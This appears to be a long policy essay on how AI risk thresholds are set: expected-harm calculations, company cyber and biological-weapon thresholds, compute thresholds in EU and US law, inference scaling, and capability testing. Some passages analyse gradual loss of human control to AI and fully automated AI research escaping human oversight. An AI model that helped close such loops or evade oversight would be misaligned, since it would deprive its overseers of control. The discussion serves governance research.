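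Testing each model would miss this, because every system could be doing exactly what its users asked. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, people can still afford to live, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues thus reject the assumption that danger begins at some level of a model's capability. They leave open whether society has "thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and list finding them as a research question. They also don't expect people to reliably notice the loss of influence, because rapid growth could mask it.

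Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring society as well as models. Their suggested measures include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and restrict AI ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that avoid them would gain an advantage. They would also strengthen human influence directly, for example by making democratic institutions faster and more representative, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

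A government could turn one of these measures into a trigger, for example by capping the share of corporate decisions left to AI. But nobody knows what share is dangerous, and by the time the trigger fired, companies might depend too heavily on the systems to give them up. The measures might also level off on their own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

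### Danger in deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and its economic effects to take decades. They think risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A very capable system with no access to money, machinery or accounts has little power. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development beyond which people can't stay in control.

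If danger doesn't begin at a particular level of capability, a trigger can't be set at that level. But Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues about noticing problems in time, because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They favour resilience over a trigger at the model. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. For example, they would counter AI-written phishing by improving email filters, browsers and staff training, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

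Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of two industries shows where people might fail to notice harm. After a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and regulators can revoke the company's license. Harm from social media is much harder to attribute, research on it is still contested, and regulators have been slow to act. Many harms that build up gradually resemble the social media case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, concentration of power and loss of social trust to matter more than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether accumulated harm could end in a permanent loss of human control, which they consider unlikely.

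Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that the risk depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They think restricting models would delay attackers by at most a few months, because freely downloadable models are close behind the best ones. Evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, but hospitals, schools and power grids would still need better defences. They admit that this requires many agencies to work together, which the US federal government has not done well.

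They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025, they called for early warning of it, although they doubted it would speed up progress without limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the normal-technology view holds unless a discontinuity of this kind occurs.

In September 2026, Narayanan went further when commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He wrote that people can stay in control without checking every task if they oversee the process at enough points. A fully closed loop could end that control, so he considers it a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute or harm thresholds. Whether the loop is closed depends on how a company organises its research, not on a model's size or test scores. An inspector could check where people still review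 the work and make decisions. But a company could remove those checks one at a time, so a rule would have to specify which must stay.

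## Setting the line by working back from expected harm

When danger rises gradually with capability, no level is an obvious place for a threshold. A rule-maker can instead decide how much harm is too much and work back to the level of capability that would cause it. Koessler and colleagues describe how to do this in three steps.

The first step is to set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how far an AI model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a stated amount of damage. The second is to map the routes by which the model's capabilities could lead to that harm. The third is to find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. A company then tests for that capability. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to help decide what new requirements power plants need.

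Measuring harm in a shared unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company apply the same limit to different dangers. Without one, its threshold for hacking might unintentionally allow far more risk than its threshold for biological weapons.

Koessler and colleagues still want capability thresholds to guide most release decisions, because risk estimates are so unreliable. The estimates are unreliable partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Even when choosing a capability threshold, a company should weigh the risk estimate alongside expert judgment.

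### From attempts to a threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to carry out the calculation. For each type of attack, they write:

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm per year, and the difference between this figure with and without AI is the harm that AI adds. The added harm is then multiplied by s, which depends on how the developer releases the model. For a public API, an online service that any developer can use, s is 1. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

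An attack usually has several stages, all of which must succeed. P is then the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. In this invented example, a model attracts more attackers and helps them with the hardest stage:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Chance of success at each stage | 50%, 40%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 20% |
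| Chance that all three succeed | 2% | 4% |
| Successful attacks a year | 20 | 50 |
| Yearly harm at $5 million each | $100 million | $250 million |

The model adds $150 million of harm a year. If the limit is $75 million, the developer could restrict access enough to halve the added harm, which means an s of 0.5. Alternatively, it could release only models that raise success at the last stage to no more than 14 percent. At that rate, 35 attacks would succeed and cause $175 million of harm, $75 million more than without AI. The capability threshold is the test score that corresponds to a 14 percent success rate.

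That answer depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If each successful attack did $10 million of harm instead of $5 million, the highest acceptable success rate at the last stage would fall from 14 to 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent that attackers manage without the model. Someone must also work out which test score corresponds to 11 or 14 percent, and a laboratory test may not predict well how real attackers would do.

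### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They acknowledge that most of their other figures are their own assumptions. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, then assume how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add to each. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 16 million more with the model. They assume that 12 percent of the added attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, which adds $19.2 billion in harm.

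| How the developer releases the model | Harm that AI adds each year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The threshold is $1 billion a year, taken from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what a public API allows. The table suggests that vetting customers would be enough, but no measurements support the values of s it uses. The result for a public API looks firmer, because it stays above $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. However, that check varies only the total cost of cybercrime, not the assumed effect of AI. The estimate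 also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

One part of the estimate does use a capability test. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues assume that 60 percent of the added attacks on large companies would succeed. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, mostly from a ransomware study, gives only 8.4 percent. They do not resolve this discrepancy, though using the lower figure would cut the estimated harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

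The calculation also does not identify a capability threshold. Most of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, the paper estimates about $49.9 billion in added harm, because it keeps the same assumptions about low-skill crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore cover models far weaker than the ones the test is meant to identify.

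Anterola and colleagues instead place their lowest cyber threshold at the first full completion of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition.

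### Biological weapons and automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to set a numerical threshold. They divide an attack into stages from planning to delivery. Models already help a lot with planning, but the later stages require materials and practical skill. If one of those stages has only a 1 percent chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1 percent chance, however good the planning. This limit is weaker where attackers have alternatives. An attacker who can try two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 19 percent chance that at least one works.

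Modern attacks of this kind are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against experience. There is also no test that covers the whole process, has been validated by outside researchers, and is hard enough that models don't already score near the maximum. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's written plans. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

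For automated AI research, the paper doesn't estimate harm, because such research has no precedent. Instead, it looks for a threshold that the main companies have already accepted in some form, and proposes progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold speed-up for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal rate over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate brings 24, so both add 12 months' worth to the usual amount.

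Progress here means the yearly rise in an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, an increase that did not cross the threshold.

This threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a long, steady acceleration. A company could advance at four times the trend for a whole year without crossing it, even though it would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what either company's wording requires. The threshold is also crossed late, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

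### What the companies' wordings have in common

The same cyber capability can cross one company's threshold but not another's. The wordings below come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
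| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold, since this version dropped the category |
| Microsoft, High (2025) | Give low- to medium-skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
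| Amazon (2025) | Give moderately skilled attackers material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use |
| Meta (2025) | Among other outcomes, fully automate a break-in to a well-protected corporate network |
| Magic (2024) | Among other conditions, cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold |

OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

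Some of these documents have newer versions or companion documents. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new "tracked capability levels" but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with risk tiers for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has such tiers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. Later that month, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

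Any wording can also go out of date as attackers and defenders change. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports growing agreement among companies on the main cyber thresholds, but calls clear thresholds inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing and old ones get fixed.

### How precisely companies state their limits

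Few companies say how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Other members of the team reviewed every score.

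Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Meta scored highest on setting a limit for acceptable risk, with 22 percent. No company stated its limit as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give the probability it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds. None set a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can get around them.

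These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do or whether their thresholds are in the right place. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, not its 2026 rewrite. But the main finding doesn't depend on small differences in scoring. If a company hasn't stated how much risk it accepts, nobody can check whether its capability thresholds keep risk below that level.

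Jackson and colleagues find similar problems in cyber thresholds. Words such as "meaningful" and "material" have no clear definition. Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI, so each model can look like a small step even as the total risk grows. The researchers propose Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events and update them as evidence arrives. However, they acknowledge that statistics can't determine how much risk is intolerable.

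### Who bears the risk

A critic could object that a limit such as $75 million a year makes a political choice look technical. The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so a thousand households losing $10,000 each count the same as one company losing $10 million. The people at risk may also gain little from the model. Jackson and colleagues class most AI cyber risks as involuntary because the people exposed to them don't control the technology. Public opinion can also take a long time to change safety standards.

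There is no neutral figure to adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite industries and countries whose acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Among AI companies, xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse starts at about $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to hundreds of billions.

But a company that avoids numbers still decides how much risk other people should bear. If it allows a model to give attackers some help, as long as the help isn't "meaningful", it has accepted some risk on those people's behalf without saying how much. Stating a number would at least give them something to challenge.

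Rules can also limit how unevenly risk falls. Many regulators cap each person's yearly risk of death, often at one in a million, and also cap the risk of accidents that kill many people. US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Individual limits would be harder to apply to AI because a cyberattack can hit anyone who depends on a connected system, whereas a nuclear regulator can consider the people who live within a mile of a plant.

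Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, since companies profit from releasing models while others bear much of the harm. Public consultation could give the people at risk a say. A regulator would still have to check the companies' risk estimates or make its own, because a binding limit gives companies a stronger reason to underestimate risk.

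## Training compute as the trigger

Regulators can apply a compute threshold without estimating expected harm, because it depends only on how much arithmetic a developer did to train a model. But training compute was always a rough proxy for danger, and it has become rougher since governments first wrote compute thresholds into law.

### How to count it

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) and each token of data (a word or part of a word). The total is therefore roughly

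C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. For example, 16,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would reach the same total in about 69 days.

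*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false report. The study also explains why compute appeals to regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Cloud companies could check it without seeing how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money.

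Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. They recommend an initial notice when the developer commits the chips, followed by more detail once the model exists. A regulator learns from the first notice that a large model is coming, but learns very little about what it will be able to do.

Compute figures are harder to check from outside than the theory suggests. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates compute from test scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with an error of that size, the true figure could be on either side of the EU threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports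 that an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 said the Act's heaviest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10²³ | A sign that the model is general-purpose, with duties on documentation and copyright | In force |
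| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Ended January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on models | Ended May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's | Law since December 2025 |

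The two state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. California also counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune a model after the original training run.

Neither EU threshold determines a model's status by itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" and treat 10²³ FLOP only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video. Even then, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, because that is one narrow task.

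The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other criteria in the Act.

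A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu puts the minimum at a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The rule spares companies that make small adjustments, but as the figures on reasoning training below show, a modification that uses little compute can still have a large effect.

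The EU has not yet changed the 10²⁵ threshold, although the Act obliges the Commission to update it when necessary. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the following month. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the Act later that year in response to problems such as missing standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 still gives 10²⁵.

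### How the proxy drifts

When the EU drafted its AI Act, between 90 and 99 percent of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. More compute meant a larger model, more data and, fairly reliably, better performance. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind jointly described how other techniques were weakening this relationship.

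The simplest case is better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If this were the only change, governments could keep up by periodically lowering the threshold. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind consider the other changes harder to correct for, because nobody knows how much capability each technique adds per operation or how the techniques interact.

Reasoning training, for example, teaches a model to work through problems in steps, and adds far more capability per operation than further pre-training. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, so this is an estimate. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems, though part of the gain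 comes from the extra computation o1 uses when it answers.

A compute threshold counts those extra operations the same as any others. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding 10 percent would bring the total to about 4.2 × 10²⁵, an increase that doesn't seem large enough to indicate a new kind of model.

The EU's one-third rule has the same weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning training to raise R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. A company that did this to another company's model would stay below one-third and avoid a provider's duties. This gap may close, because reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

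DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, the larger model it imitated, with 3 percent of the training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the smaller model, not its teacher. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

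Developers also use models to write training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts such compute, but the 2023 US order did not. The EU's count may still miss some compute, such as that used to run models that filter data or design practice tasks. The rules also generally leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

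The final source of drift appears after training, when people give a model tools or more computing time. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by letting them use software tools.

Together, these changes can put a less capable model above the threshold and a more capable one below it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the EU threshold. It thinks OpenAI's o3-mini, released in 2025, is probably below the threshold because the model is small. Yet o3-mini is far better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and science.

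### Computing at the time of use

Inference scaling means letting a model do more computation when it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it could break the whole approach of compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, he treats an increase of one order of magnitude in inference compute as worth 0.7 orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would still be well below every threshold in the table meant for the most advanced models.

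Few users could afford this for every question, but someone with a harmful purpose might need it only for a few important tasks. Ord acknowledges that many methods reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help. In early 2025 he expected companies to keep pushing these plateaus back, and noted that OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

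Changing the law to count inference compute would be awkward, because a model's status would depend on how each customer used it. Ord suggests a two-part threshold instead. It would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, that are trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against public test results. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best model in each group generated to reach a given score.

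One group needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on the same graduate-level science test, while a group with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post gives 1.4. On either figure, extra thinking can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute.

This exchange rate is compatible with Ord's argument. His rule of thumb implies that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute. If the factor of 14 held across the whole range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷, which is less than the 10,000 in his example.

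The better reply is that the rate doesn't hold throughout. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Larger models also tended to gain more from extra tokens on hard tasks. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, an open model it released at the same time. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to serve customers.

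So the evidence weakens Ord's most dramatic example, but thresholds are still imprecise by a factor of about ten. A government worried about what models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do might need to set its threshold at 10²⁵ as a buffer, and accept that it will cover more models. The buffer may also have to grow, since newer models can generally use more tokens before their performance levels off.

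The data have limits too. There are few results for any one combination of training compute, tokens and release date, and most of the tests have answers that are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla didn't study repeated sampling, in which a user has the model try many times and keeps the best result. Repeated sampling could matter for hacking, because an attacker can often tell whether an attempt worked.

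Ord's other argument concerns inference compute that developers use during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers without the long thinking, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind did something similar in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started out knowing only the rules of the board game Go. Within three days, it won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated a world champion. After 40 days, it played at roughly a professional's level even without searching ahead, which is the equivalent of answering by intuition.

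Nobody knows how far this would work for language models, which usually have no signal as clear as winning or losing a game. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, because models are getting smaller relative to the compute that goes into them, and the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests is falling by a median factor of 73 a year. That figure is very uncertain, and one alternative calculation gives 27.

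A rule that counts synthetic data generation would include much of this compute, so the developer might well cross the EU threshold. Ord is concerned about when oversight begins. He reads the Act as requiring it only once a model is deployed, so a company could repeat the process many times internally before outsiders learned how capable its models had become.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

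Training runs grow every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. It projects the total compute that companies will use for AI, estimates the share that will go into training, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

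| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within its intervals. Their forecast relies on a database of notable models, so its medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But the forecast also includes models that companies may never offer in Europe.

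Epoch AI's list, which covers releases up to the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are estimated to be above 10²⁶. Another 22 models were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it. These figures fit the forecast for the end of 2025, but they are too old to test the later ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its forecast for the start of 2030 is more than 200, with a range from 61 to 528 depending mainly on investment and how many companies train large models.

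The EU may struggle to examine so many models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. If 165 models were in scope, there would be more than four for each member of staff, and many would be old models that had long since ceased to be among the most capable.

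### A first filter, and where to put it

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for using training compute as a first filter, not as the sole basis for choosing safeguards. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if it measures danger poorly. A harmless model that crosses it leads to some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious error, because nobody may examine that model.

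In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker calls the compute thresholds then in use shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones released only a year or two earlier. If governments use compute at all, she recommends that they adjust the threshold to the models being released and combine it with other measures of risk.

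Both positions fit the evidence on drift because they concern different models. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect the most advanced capabilities to continue appearing first in models trained with close to the most compute, and a filter can catch those models. Hooker's criticism applies most strongly to the smaller models that reach the same capabilities later. The Commission could use its power to designate models below the threshold to cover some of these, but only if its staff notice them.

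Erben and colleagues therefore ask what a threshold is for. One meant to cover every model with a given capability must fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover the most advanced models must rise as training runs grow. Suppose both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold. After three years, the first threshold would need to be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP and the second about 9 × 10²⁶, more than 2,000 times higher.

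They choose the second purpose and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also describe a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90 percent intervals run from 6 to 35.

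A relative threshold gives regulators a steadier workload, but developers also need to know in advance whether it covers them. Kumar and Manning suggest measuring against the largest model at the start of each quarter, which would give companies a fixed number to plan around. Regulators would still need reliable figures for the largest model, and its developer might prefer to keep them secret.

The more basic difficulty is that a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a later model with the same ability may need only a third as much training compute. By then, the relative threshold might have risen to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would exclude a model that was just as dangerous, unless society had built better defences in the meantime or a capability test brought the model back into scope.

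## Capability tests as the trigger

A compute threshold can select models for closer examination, but only tests can show what those models can do. Developers have the most experience with such tests in biology, where they use question sets, sessions with experts, and trials that compare people with and without AI. Since 2025, the quickest tests have stopped producing clear results, and the slowest have produced results only after newer models had replaced the ones tested.

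### How developers test a model

The quickest test is a set of questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several sets that the company used to test ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software for its user. One set has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures, each altered by the testers to include a serious error. The model reads what went wrong in the laboratory and must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42 percent on the same test, and ChatGPT agent scored lower. Another set covers practical knowledge that people usually gain only by doing the work. The model beat the score that marks the top fifth of experts, 63 percent, but did not beat the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus.

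To find out what a model knows, testers have to stop it from refusing, so OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version. Testers also have to stop the model from looking up the answers. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model scored 43 percent on the laboratory procedures, just above the median expert. After the company did more to exclude answers that o3 could have retrieved, the score fell below the median.

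In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. But it made mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind gives its experts a summary of what the internet alone offers at each stage of an attack, so that they judge only what the model adds.

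Red-teaming can find what a fixed set of questions misses, but the result depends on the testers and the version of the model they get. While SecureBio, an outside testing group, was examining ChatGPT agent, the model apparently began answering after one short step instead of working through long chains of searches. It then scored below the older o3 on two of SecureBio's tests.

An uplift trial directly measures how much AI helps people by randomly assigning them to work with AI or with the internet alone, then comparing the results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. The advantage disappeared on one task where everyone received the key scientific paper.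 The researchers suspect that AI was most useful for finding information, which the paper already provided.

### Early-warning thresholds

Because tests take time, a developer can set an early-warning threshold below the capability threshold itself. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models often enough to have warning before any reached a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. A model that reaches the lower threshold could reach the critical level before the next assessment. The company should therefore study it more closely and prepare safeguards, even though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

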